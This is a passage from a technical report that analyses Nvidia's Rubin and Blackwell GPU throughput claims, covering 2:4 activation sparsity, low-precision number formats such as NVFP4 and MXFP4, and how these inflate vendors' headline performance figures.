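The two multiplications in attention normally take the same number of operations, and only the second can be sparse. If a model uses sparsity in attention alone, s is therefore half of attention's share of all matrix operations. For s to reach 30%, attention must make up 60% of these operations, which takes a long context. If the linear layers are sparse too, only the first attention multiplication stays dense. The table gives the effective rate in petaflops for both cases (own calculations). It assumes that everything runs in NVFP4, the only format for which Nvidia lists a sparse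 figure, and that arithmetic is the bottleneck.

| Attention's share of matrix operations | Sparsity in attention only | Sparsity in linear layers too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 36.1 | 47.9 |
| 60% | 38.5 | 44.3 |
| 100% | 41.2 | 41.2 |

So attention alone cannot bring a model above about 41 petaflops. To get close to 50, a model has to drop activations in its linear layers.

Ibarra and colleagues, however, write that the sparse path runs at twice the dense rate, which would make the peak 70 petaflops. Nvidia doesn't explain why it quotes 50. Power or data movement could limit the sparse path. Or 50 could already be an average, since a model with 60% of its operations at 70 petaflops and the rest at 35 would average exactly 50, but that is only a guess. If the sparse path does reach 70, s = 30% gives 41.2 petaflops instead of 38.5.

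### The fivefold gain over Blackwell

Nvidia advertises Rubin as up to five times as fast as Blackwell in inference. *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (Tom's Hardware, March 2026) and *vLLM Support for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (vLLM team, October 2026) both repeat the factor without a sparsity label. The ratios below are this report's own calculations from peak figures in petaflops. "Blackwell" refers to the GB200 version.

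| Comparison | Rubin | Earlier chip | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVFP4, sparse Rubin against dense Blackwell | 50 | 10 | 5.0 |
| NVFP4, both dense | 35 | 10 | 3.5 |
| NVFP4, both sparse | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| NVFP4, sparse Rubin against dense Blackwell Ultra | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
| NVFP4, both dense, Blackwell Ultra | 35 | 15 | 2.3 |
| NVFP4, both sparse, Blackwell Ultra | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| FP8, both dense | 17.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
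| BF16, both dense | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The fivefold gain compares a sparse figure for Rubin with a dense one for Blackwell. Comparing dense figures gives a gain of 3.5 times, which Chu and colleagues attribute to Rubin's design: it has 224 processor blocks to Blackwell's 160 (1.4 times as many), each block does twice as much FP4 work per cycle, and the clock is 25% faster. The usual formula gives a matching dense figure for Rubin, since 224 blocks × 32,768 multiply-accumulates per block per cycle × 2 operations × 2.38 billion cycles per second is 34.9 petaflops.

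BF16 gains much less because Nvidia doubled the work per cycle only for FP8 and FP4. A developer who trains in BF16 gets a peak 1.6 times Blackwell's, less than a third of the advertised factor. Rubin draws up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell, so the gains per watt are smaller than the gains per chip.

The factor of five is reasonably defensible. Blackwell's sparse figure required pruned weights, which hardly anyone used, so in practice 10 petaflops was the peak for nearly all its users. AMD even removed structured sparsity from several low-precision formats on its MI355X to save silicon, according to Chu and colleagues. If Rubin's users can get 50 petaflops by setting a flag, then 50 against 10 fairly compares what customers can obtain. The ratio of 2.5 is consistent in what it counts, but it includes a Blackwell mode that nearly all users left off.

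This defense works only if the model stays accurate with the flag on and most of its work really does run faster.

### Tests of accuracy

In July, before Nvidia had published any accuracy data, Ibarra and colleagues doubted that a model could lose half its attention scores without losing accuracy. In August, Nvidia showed results for Qwen3.5, a large open model, whose benchmark scores with sparsity were close to those without it. Nvidia also showed two nearly identical images from an image model, one generated with sparsity and one without, which ServeTheHome called a single handpicked data point. Both results come from real hardware, but Nvidia chose the models and the tests.

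The closest independent evidence comes from Qin, who imposed the 2:4 pattern on activations in two 8-billion-parameter models. Qin did not have a Rubin chip. The tests compare sparse FP8 values with dense 4-bit values because the two have the same nominal speed on Blackwell. The differences are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the sparse version did worse.

| Values made sparse | Model | Dense alternative | Math problems (GSM8K) | Long-context tasks (RULER) |
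| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention scores | Llama-3.1-8B | NVFP4 | −2.8 | +4.0 |
| Attention scores | Qwen3-8B | NVFP4 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Inputs to linear layers | Qwen3-8B | MXFP4 | −26.0 | −0.7 |

Attention still works well when a model keeps only the two highest of every four scores. Qin found that this sharpens attention, which helps the model retrieve facts from a long text but did not improve its reasoning. The small losses in math may be noise.

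Making the inputs to the linear layers sparse, however, lowered Qwen3-8B's math score by 26 points and did worse than using MXFP4, a weaker 4-bit format than NVFP4. Rubin can't get close to 50 petaflops without sparsity in these layers.

Qin's result doesn't refute Nvidia's, because the Qwen3.5 model is about 50 times as large, and larger models may tolerate the loss better. Qin also made every layer sparse, whereas Nvidia's software could leave the sensitive ones dense. But Qin stored the surviving values in 8 bits, and Rubin's sparse mode has only 4. On this evidence, sparse attention looks safe for many uses, but sparse linear layers need an independent test on demanding tasks before anyone relies on them.

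### Tests of speed

Several benchmarks compare Rubin with Blackwell, but none of them isolates the sparse mode.

In MLPerf Training v6.1, published in November 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported that Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as Blackwell Ultra on seven tasks. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) had forecast a similar speedup in January, of 1.5 to 2 times for most software. The measured speedups are below the dense FP4 ratio of 2.3, as expected when memory and communication take part of the time. However, Nvidia rates training at the dense figure, so these results can't confirm the 50 petaflops.

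Inference gains are larger. In September's MLPerf Inference round, Nvidia reported that Rubin reached up to 2.5 times Blackwell Ultra's throughput on the language model DeepSeek-R1 and up to 3.7 times on Qwen3-VL, which also handles images, according to the Russian site electrikman.ru (*NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1*, 2026). The vLLM team measured 7.8 times the throughput of a GB200 on AgentX, an AI agent benchmark, with both systems responding equally fast to each user.

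The gain of 3.7 does not by itself support the sparse figure, even though it is higher than 50/15. The gain of 7.8 is higher than any ratio of peak figures in NVFP4, so something other than arithmetic throughput must account for part of these gains. Memory is one likely cause. The vLLM team puts Rubin's memory bandwidth at about 2.4 times the GB200's, and the links between GPUs are faster too.

The cloud company CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1 on a pre-production Rubin rack, apparently without activation sparsity. Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with their own Blackwell Ultra data and found that Rubin delivered about twice the throughput per megawatt at moderate speeds per user and about four times at 200 tokens per second. Rubin can evidently beat Blackwell Ultra by a wide margin with the sparse mode off, so a large inference gain is weak evidence that the mode works.

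A better test would run one model on one Rubin system with the flag on and off, and report both speed and accuracy. No such independent test appears to be public yet. Until one is, 35 petaflops is the better figure for comparing Rubin with other chips. A buyer who plans to use sparse attention on long documents might assume 38 to 41 petaflops if attention runs in NVFP4 and arithmetic is the bottleneck.

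## What smaller number formats gain and what they cost

Rubin's dense peak is 35 petaflops in NVFP4 but only about a ninth of that in BF16. Small formats are used far more widely than 2:4 sparsity, but a model rarely runs entirely in 4 bits, and rounding can make it less accurate. The gain is therefore smaller than the ratio of the peak figures, sometimes much smaller.

### Why fewer bits are faster

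Smaller formats need less circuitry and less data movement. The reduction in circuitry can be large because multiplying two floating-point numbers means adding their exponents and multiplying their mantissas, and the size of the mantissa multiplier grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length. Nvidia notes that matrix multiplications in FP8 also take fewer instructions.

On Nvidia's chips, the throughput ratio between formats seems to be set by data movement, which depends on how many bits each value takes up in memory. TF32 and FP16 both have 10 mantissa bits, according to the table of formats in *eXmY* (2024), so they need about the same multiplier. But a TF32 value takes up 32 bits in memory, compared with 16 for FP16, and the H100 runs TF32 at half the FP16 rate. BF16 and FP16 both take up 16 bits and run at the same speed, even though BF16 has only 7 mantissa bits and could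 use a multiplier about half as large (own calculation).

In Epoch AI's 2023 hardware data, chips ran about 8 times as fast in FP16 on tensor cores as in FP32, and about 13 times as fast in INT8. Epoch equated the speedups from low-precision formats to 3 to 9 years of ordinary FP32 progress. Much of the speedup came from the tensor cores, since the FP32 baseline ran on ordinary cores. The step from FP16 to INT8 better isolates the effect of halving the bits, and its average speedup was about 1.6 times (own calculation).

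### Where the doubling rule fails

The table gives peak throughput relative to BF16 on the same chip. The Blackwell columns come from Nvidia's training study *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), and the Rubin column is this report's calculation from the product page.

| Bits | Blackwell (GB200) | Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 |
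| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8.8 |

By Nvidia's figures, peak FP4 throughput on Blackwell Ultra is exactly three times peak FP8 throughput. Del Sozzo and colleagues give a ratio of 3.1, probably differing only because of rounding. The ratio between two formats on one chip depends partly on how much silicon the designers gave to each. Nvidia favored FP4 on Blackwell Ultra, and both FP8 and FP4 on Rubin.

FP6 runs no faster than FP8, probably because each 6-bit value takes up a whole byte, as an 8-bit value does. *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, the forum thread on Nvidia's desktop chip, reports tests of two tensor core instructions with dense FP4 data. One packs two values into each byte and reached the chip's full dense rate. The other, whose name lists 8-, 6- and 4-bit formats, gives every value a whole byte and reached only half that rate, about 256 trillion operations per second. Data-center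 Blackwell chips use different instructions, so this explanation is only a guess for them, but it fits their FP6 rate. Programmers risk getting half the available FP4 rate on GB10 because the byte-wide instruction is the natural one to try first.

To reach the higher peak, both matrices must also be in the small format. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its open model of the same name, notes that multiplying FP4 weights by FP8 activations has the same peak on existing hardware as multiplying FP8 by FP8. A "4-bit model" may therefore do all its arithmetic at the 8-bit rate, though future chips could in theory make the mixed multiplication a third more efficient.

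### Rounding, range and shared scales

Fewer mantissa bits make rounding coarser, and fewer exponent bits narrow the range of values a format can represent. The last two columns here are this report's own calculations. The rounding error is the largest relative error for values well inside the format's range.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest rounding error | Largest value divided by smallest nonzero value |
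| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.4% | 4 × 10^78 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.05% | 1 trillion |
| FP8, wide-range version | 5 | 2 | 11% | 4 billion |
| FP8, finer version | 4 | 3 | 6% | 230,000 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 20% | 12 |

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. The largest magnitude is 12 times the smallest nonzero one, which is far too narrow a range for the weights or activations of a whole layer. *Block scaling* addresses this by dividing a matrix into short blocks and storing one scale factor for each.

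In NVFP4 a block has 16 values, and its scale is an FP8 number:

scale = largest magnitude in the block / 6

Dividing by the scale turns the largest value in a block into 6, the top of the FP4 range. The table shows six invented values from one block. The largest is 4.5, so the scale is 0.75.

| Original value | 4.5 | 2.9 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divided by 0.75 | 6 | 3.87 | −1.6 | 1.07 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
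| Nearest FP4 value | 6 | 4 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 0.75 again (NVFP4) | 4.5 | 3 | −1.125 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Same values in MXFP4 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

MXFP4, an industry-standard format, uses blocks of 32 values and restricts scales to powers of two. Here the scale rounds up from 0.75 to 1, which leaves the top of the FP4 range unused and rounds 4.5 to 4.

Outliers are the main problem. If the largest value in the block were 45 instead of 4.5, the scale would be 7.5, and every value smaller than about 1.9 would round to zero. Shorter blocks limit the damage, because an outlier can affect at most 15 other values in NVFP4, compared with 31 in MXFP4.

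NVFP4 also has one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix, which keeps the block scales within the range of FP8. The tensor core multiplies each block's partial result by the block scales before adding it to the total. With an 8-bit scale for every 16 values, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per value. This agrees with Nvidia's estimate that NVFP4 reduces memory use by a factor of about 1.8 compared with FP8, rather than 2.

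### What stays in higher precision during training

Training a linear layer takes three matrix multiplications. One computes the layer's outputs. The other two compute *gradients*, which tell the training program how to change the weights and the layers before them. In Nvidia's 2025 method, most linear layers use NVFP4 for all three. Other parts of the job keep larger formats:

| Part of the training job | Format |
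| --- | --- |
| Most linear layers | NVFP4 |
| About 15% of linear layers, mostly at the end of the network | BF16 |
| The two multiplications inside attention, softmax and normalization | BF16 or FP32 |
| Embeddings and output layer | BF16 or FP32 |
| Master copy of the weights, stored gradients and optimizer state | FP32 |

Training with 4-bit weights keeps a higher-precision master copy because each step changes a weight so little that rounding to 4 bits would erase the change.

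Nvidia's engineers found that training diverged (the error grew instead of shrinking) when they put every linear layer in FP4, so the 15% is more than a precaution. Newer methods have not removed the problem. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the paper's improved recipe in every linear layer diverged after 300 billion tokens.

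Nvidia's method also needs three tricks, and removing any of them made a 12-billion-parameter model train worse.

- *Stochastic rounding* keeps small gradients from vanishing. A gradient of 0.1 lies between the FP4 values 0 and 0.5, and ordinary rounding always turns it into 0. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so it is right on average.
- A *random Hadamard transform* mixes 16 neighboring values so that an outlier spreads over all of them. The program transforms both matrices, and the mixing cancels out in their product.
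- *Two-dimensional scaling* gives each 16 × 16 square of weights one scale. The gradient calculation reads the weight matrix sideways, and with one-dimensional blocks it would see differently rounded weights from those that produced the output.

All of this takes time that a peak figure leaves out.

### How well models train in 8 and 4 bits

FP8 training is no longer controversial. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits DeepSeek-V3 with showing that 8-bit formats work at frontier scale. By 2025 Nvidia was using FP8 rather than BF16 as the baseline in its main test of NVFP4.

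The usual measure of damage is the *loss gap*, the relative increase in the model's prediction error over a run in a larger format. Nvidia ran the first long test, training a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens. The loss gap to FP8 stayed below 1% for most of the run and ended slightly above 1.5%. Benchmark scores mostly changed little. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The coding average fell from 59.5 with FP8 to 56.7 with NVFP4, a drop Nvidia suspects is noise.

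In 2026 Nvidia trained much larger models this way. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, or experts. The model has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. A full BF16 run for comparison would have been very expensive, so Nvidia instead took copies of Ultra at three points in training and continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens.

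The table also includes Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, who trained 8-billion-parameter models of the Llama 3 design.

| Parameters (active) | Tokens | Format | Loss gap | Compared with | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | about 1.5% | FP8 run | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | about 1.5% | BF16 run | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
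| 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | about 2.5% | BF16 run | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4, improved recipe | under 1.2% | BF16 run | Agrusa and colleagues |
| 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | NVFP4, improved recipe | under 0.81% | BF16 run | Agrusa and colleagues |
| 8 billion | up to 160 billion | NVFP4 | 0.87–1.34% | BF16 run | Hu |
| 20 billion | 2 billion | MXFP4, simulated | 0.2% | BF16 run | Wang and colleagues |
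| 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.4% | short BF16 branches | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

Ultra's small gap is the most encouraging result, but the true gap is probably larger, because each branch started with weights from NVFP4 training and had less than 0.4% of the full run's tokens to recover. Two of the three gaps were wider at the end of the branch than at the start. The third shrank to 0.03%, but only because training was unstable in both formats. NVFP4 doesn't seem to have caused that instability, since switching to BF16 did not fix it.

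Small problems can also show up late. By the end of Super's training, 7% of its weight gradients were exactly zero. In a comparison on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weak recipes often looked better than strong ones early on. That finding is a reason to discount the 2-billion-token result from Wang and colleagues at AMD.

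### Models that run in 4 bits

Small formats are easier to use for inference than for training because inference needs no gradients. Many open models now come with 4-bit weights, but their developers choose carefully which weights to shrink. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) compares three such models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its experts in MXFP4 and leaves attention, embeddings and the output layer unquantized. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking stores most experts in a 4-bit integer format and nearly everything else in BF16. DeepSeek's release uses FP4 for experts and mostly FP8 elsewhere. Experts hold most of these models' weights, so shrinking mainly the experts saves most of the memory that a 4-bit format could.

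DeepSeek introduced FP4 to the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro only after the main training run, by continuing to train the model with rounded expert weights so that it adapted to the rounding. Nvidia similarly offers the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) in both NVFP4 and BF16.

4-bit weights alone do not bring the FP4 arithmetic rate, as DeepSeek-V4 shows, because the activations must also be rounded to 4 bits. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) does this for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek ships with 4-bit expert weights and 8-bit activations, and combines FP4 with 2:4 sparsity on Rubin. When the method was applied to all of the model's linear layers, the converted model scored higher than the original on two of four benchmarks, so the loss from 4-bit activations need not be large.

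Smaller weights can still speed up a model limited mainly by memory bandwidth. When a GB10 generates text for a single user, 4-bit weights are about twice as fast as 8-bit ones, according to an estimate in the forum thread. Counting the block scales lowers the maximum speedup to 1.8 times (own calculation).

Image generation depends more on arithmetic. *RTX 5090* (Blackstein, 2025) reports Nvidia's measurements of the image model FLUX.1-dev on a gaming card. FP4 was about 1.7 times as fast as FP8 and 2.9 times as fast as BF16. It also cut memory use from 23.3 to 9.9 gigabytes.

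### How long a new format takes to spread

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) tracks which number formats developers used to train their models. FP16 and BF16 each gained some use in the first two years, reached half of models by about the third year, and became the default within five. Epoch expected FP8 to follow the same pattern and become standard by around 2028.

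Frontier models may be ahead of that date. Epoch could identify the format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and many leading developers have stopped publishing such details. Epoch also found that early users of a format tend to be near the frontier, so the missing models are probably the first to use new formats. In September 2025, Nvidia already described FP8 training as widely adopted, though it has a commercial interest in that adoption.

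Blackwell, which supports FP4, began shipping in late 2024, and Nvidia described Nemotron 3 Super about a year and a half later. If FP4 training spread as quickly after the first shipments as the earlier formats did, half of models would use it around late 2027 and it would become the default by late 2029 (own extrapolation). It could easily take longer, because FP4, unlike the earlier formats, can make training diverge when developers use it throughout a network. All the runs above with more than a trillion tokens in NVFP4 were Nvidia's own. Inference in 4 bits is spreading faster, since a developer can convert a finished model without risking a training run.

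### From peak ratio to effective gain

A format that is twice as fast isn't worth a factor of two if the model needs more training to reach the same quality. A simple measure is

effective gain = speed ratio / ratio of operations needed for equal quality

A format that is twice as fast but needs 10% more operations has an effective gain of 2 / 1.1 = 1.82.

The speed ratio itself is lower than the ratio of the peaks because some layers stay at 16 bits. Let f be the share of BF16 running time that moves to the small format and r the ratio of the two peaks. Then

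speed ratio = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/r)

If 15% of the work stays in BF16, f is 0.85. A share of 25% is also realistic. In 4-bit training tests for Huawei's Ascend chips, *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) puts about 75% of the active parameters in layers that use FP4. The table shows the speed ratio for both shares (own calculations, assuming arithmetic is the only bottleneck).

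| Chip | Peak ratio, FP4 to BF16 | 15% of work in BF16 | 25% of work in BF16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 6 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Rubin | 8.75 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Rubin's ratio of peak FP4 to peak BF16 throughput is more than twice Blackwell's, but its speedup over running everything in BF16 is only 47% higher than Blackwell's when 15% of the work stays in BF16, and 30% higher when 25% does. Even if the FP4 work took no time, the speedup could not exceed 6.7 times in the first case or 4 times in the second.

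A developer who already trains in FP8 gains less from moving to FP4. On a GB200, with the same 15% kept in BF16, FP8 training is 1.7 times as fast as BF16 training, and FP4 training is 1.6 times as fast as FP8 training, not twice as fast (own calculation).

Measured speedups are lower still. On one Blackwell-type GPU, Hu's model processed 18,800 tokens per second in BF16 and 27,600, or 1.47 times as many, in NVFP4 with Nvidia's standard software. Computing scales, packing values and rearranging matrices offset much of the gain. Hu wrote custom code that merges these steps with the surrounding calculations, and the fastest version reached 37,900 tokens per second, or 2.0 times the BF16 rate.

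### The cost of reaching equal quality

Very few studies measure the extra operations, the second half of the formula. Wang and colleagues did, by comparing how many steps training took to reach a fixed loss target. Basic MXFP4 training needed 20% more steps than BF16, and 5% more after they stopped weights from oscillating between neighboring FP4 values. But they checked the loss only every 768 steps, and 5% is exactly one such interval, so the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10% (own calculation).

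A more solid figure comes from Nvidia's 2025 study, in which an 8-billion-parameter model needed 36% more tokens in MXFP4 than in NVFP4 to reach the same loss. The two formats have the same number of bits per value (before scales) and the same peak throughput, but if both ran at that peak, MXFP4 would reach that loss at only 74% of NVFP4's speed (own calculation, 1/1.36).

That result also gives a rough exchange rate. The loss gaps to BF16 were about 2.5% for MXFP4 and 1.5% for NVFP4, so closing one percentage point took 36% more tokens. Applying the same rate to Hu's runs gives these effective gains over BF16 (own calculations):

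| Recipe | Speed ratio | Loss gap | Extra tokens needed | Effective gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVFP4, standard software | 1.47 | 1.34% | 51% | 0.97 |
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 31% | 1.10 |
| MXFP4, custom code | 1.98 | 2.11% | 91% | 1.03 |

On this strict measure, 4-bit training gave these models almost no benefit. The estimate probably understates the benefit, because it uses an exchange rate between loss and tokens from a run with over six times as many tokens. Loss falls faster early in training, so a shorter run needs fewer extra tokens to close the same gap. A developer could also close part of the gap with a larger model instead of more data.

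Equal loss may be the wrong standard as well. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model matched its FP8 counterpart on most benchmarks despite a loss gap of about 1.5%. Judged by benchmark scores, the smaller format has almost no penalty, and the effective gain is close to the speed ratio. Hu found that the recipes ranked differently on benchmarks than on training loss, so neither measure can replace the other.

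Better training recipes reduce the penalty by either standard. Ultra's gap of 0.4% is equivalent to 13% more tokens at the exchange rate. Nvidia also found that switching to BF16 near the end of training closes much of the gap. If the last fifth of the tokens ran in BF16, a speed ratio of 2.8 would fall to about 2 (own calculation), which is still a large gain.

### Can the gains continue?

Patel (2024) reports that Nvidia credits smaller number formats with a factor of up to 16 in a 1,000-fold increase in single-chip throughput over ten years, more than any other source. Better manufacturing contributed a factor of 2.5. The argument for counting smaller formats like any other progress is that customers run models in them. A company that serves a model twice as fast has no reason to care whether the gain came from better transistors or shorter numbers.

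Del Sozzo and colleagues object to this kind of accounting, which underlies "Huang's law", the claim, named after Nvidia's chief executive, that GPUs are improving very fast. They argue that a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one, and that mixing formats nearly doubles the estimated rate of progress. They also think it implausible that bit widths can keep shrinking.

A 4-bit format can be halved only twice, and a 2-bit number can take only four values. Each halving would also bring a smaller speedup. If a future GB200-like chip ran a 2-bit format at twice its FP4 rate, and 15% of the work stayed in BF16, training would be 1.4 times as fast as with FP4, even if the model lost no accuracy (own calculation).

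The smaller formats already available have not yet delivered their full gains, though. Few developers train in FP4, standard software gets much less than the hardware allows, and most models keep some layers at 16 bits. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. FP4 may explain part of the difference, but faster memory and better serving software could explain it too.

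When measuring past progress, it makes sense to count a format's effective gain, starting from the year developers adopted it. For training, using a chip's launch-day FP4 figure would overstate the gain and count it several years too early.

Nvidia's tensor cores went from 16-bit inputs in 2017 to 4-bit inputs in 2024, two halvings in seven years. If each halving doubles throughput, shorter formats alone added 22% a year to the growth of the highest peak figure. At the same pace, formats would reach a single bit in 2031 (own calculations). Extending the old trend beyond that year would require another source for the 22%, because a number format can't have less than one bit.

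## Separating the factors in a headline gain

Shorter formats are one of several things that raise a vendor's *headline figure*, the peak throughput it puts first in its announcements. A switch from dense to sparse figures raises it too, and so does a second die in the package. To separate these effects, start with *common-precision dense throughput*, which means the dense figures of both chips in one and the same number format. The rest of the headline gain splits into two factors:

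headline gain = gain in common-precision dense throughput × format factor × sparsity factor

A chip's format ratio is its dense peak in its headline format divided by its dense peak in the common format. For example, a GPU in a GB200 has dense peaks of 10 petaflops in FP4 and 2.5 in BF16, so its format ratio is 4. The format factor is the newer chip's format ratio divided by the older chip's. The sparsity factor is calculated the same way, but each chip's ratio is its headline figure divided by its dense figure in the same format. The sparsity factor is 2 when the newer chip's headline figure is sparse and the older chip's is dense, and 1 when both are sparse at the usual sparsity ratio.

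With these definitions the identity is exact, but how the gain divides among the factors depends on the common format, so it has to be specified in any comparison. Rubin's fivefold gain over Blackwell is 1.6 × 2.2 × 1.4 with BF16 as the common format and 3.5 × 1.0 × 1.4 with FP8 (own calculations, like all unsourced ratios and doubling times below).

The first term can be split once more:

gain in common-precision dense throughput = ratio of dies per package × gain per die

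### Nvidia's thousandfold gain in eight years

At the Computex trade show in June 2024, Nvidia's Jensen Huang showed a chart of GPU performance rising 1,000-fold in eight years. It ran from the 2016 P100, at 19 trillion FP16 operations per second, to Blackwell, at 20,000 trillion. The exact ratio is 1,053, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024). Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the Blackwell figure is for FP4 with sparsity.

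The P100 has no sparse mode, so the sparsity factor is 2. Blackwell runs FP4 at four times its 16-bit rate, so the format factor is 4. Dividing 1,053 by the product of these factors, 8, leaves about 132. This is the ratio of Blackwell's dense 16-bit peak, 2,500 trillion operations per second, to the P100's 19 trillion. Blackwell also has two dies to the P100's one.

| What the comparison leaves out | Remaining gain | Doubling time (years) |
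| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1,053 | 0.80 |
| Sparsity | 526 | 0.88 |
| Sparsity and the change of format | 132 | 1.14 |
| Sparsity, the change of format and the second die | 66 | 1.32 |

Critics of the claim noticed the change of format but missed the sparsity. The Next Platform divided the claimed gain by 4 and got 263. The blogger Saplin, in *Nvidia's 1000x Performance Boost Claim Verified*, got the same number by redrawing the chart with FP16 figures throughout. His figures of 1,979 teraflops for the H100 and 5,000 for Blackwell are both sparse. Saplin also complained that Nvidia hadn't explained the difference between the formats or mentioned the loss of precision. His own mistake suggests that the sparsity was even easier to overlook.

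The choice of product variants also increased the headline gain. Slides by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, list the P100 at 21.2 teraflops, so the 19 on Huang's chart is probably for the slower PCIe card. The 20,000 is for the GB200, which is rated higher than the standalone B200 at 18,000. Going from 21.2 to 18,000 is a gain of about 850 times instead of 1,053, or 106 after the division by 8.

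Even the 132-fold gain from the P100 to Blackwell overstates the trend, because it includes the one-time gain from tensor cores. The V100, which introduced them, had 6.6 times the P100's throughput. From the V100 to Blackwell, dense 16-bit throughput rose 20-fold in seven years, doubling every 1.6 years. Throughput per die rose 10-fold, doubling every 2.1 years.

### What a one-off factor does to a doubling time

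Let F be the format factor times the sparsity factor, and T the number of years between the two chips. Taking logarithms of the identity turns the product into a sum:

log2(headline gain) = log2(common-precision gain) + log2(F)

Dividing by T gives doublings per year, the inverse of the doubling time D:

1/D(headline) = 1/D(common) + log2(F)/T

For Huang's chart, F is 8 and T is 8 years, so the last term is 3/8, or 0.375 doublings a year. The common-precision gain adds 1/1.14, or 0.88. The sum is 1.25 doublings a year, so the headline doubling time is 0.80 years. The changes in format and sparsity would have doubled the headline figure every 2.7 years even if Nvidia's chips had not become any faster at 16 bits.

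A factor of 8 adds three doublings whether the comparison covers two years or sixteen. These affect the calculated doubling time less over sixteen years than over two, when they can outnumber the doublings in common-precision throughput. The table assumes that common-precision throughput doubles every 1.5 years and shows the doubling time calculated from headline figures.

| One-off factor F | Over 2 years | Over 4 years | Over 8 years | Over 16 years |
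| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no change) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.17 |

Comparisons between one generation and the next are therefore the most vulnerable, and they are the ones that vendors publish most often.

The headline gain is even less reliable as a basis for extrapolation. Extending Huang's chart for another eight years at the same pace gives another factor of 1,053, while the common-precision pace gives 132. Formats and sparsity would have to supply the remaining factor of 8, but the two halvings left below 4 bits would supply only a factor of 4 if each doubled throughput.

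### Huang's law and Dally's account of it

Nvidia had been making claims of this kind for some time. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), an article on Nvidia's blog, traces the name "Huang's law" to IEEE Spectrum and credits a Wall Street Journal column with popularizing it. The law has no fixed statement, and Nvidia has updated it with each generation, always using the smallest format that each chip supports. The slides in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) contain three versions that start from the K20X, a 2012 GPU.

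| Version | Chips | Gain | Years | Doubling time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dally, 2023 | K20X to A100 | 317 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Dally, 2023 | K20X to H100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Dally, 2024 | K20X to B200 | 5,000 | 12 | 0.98 |
| Huang, 2024 | P100 to Blackwell | 1,000 | 8 | 0.80 |

Huang's version has the shortest doubling time because it skips the slow years from 2012 to 2016, when the figure on Dally's chart rose only 5.4-fold.

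The vertical axis of that chart is labelled "Int 8 TOPS", but the K20X figure is for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and the V100 figure is for FP16. Notes beside the points name the format or feature each chip added, such as structured sparsity for the A100, so an attentive viewer could work out what had changed.

Dally went further than Huang and divided the gain among its causes. His factors multiply to 1,000 in the 2023 version and 4,800 in the 2024 version.

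| Cause | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number representation | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
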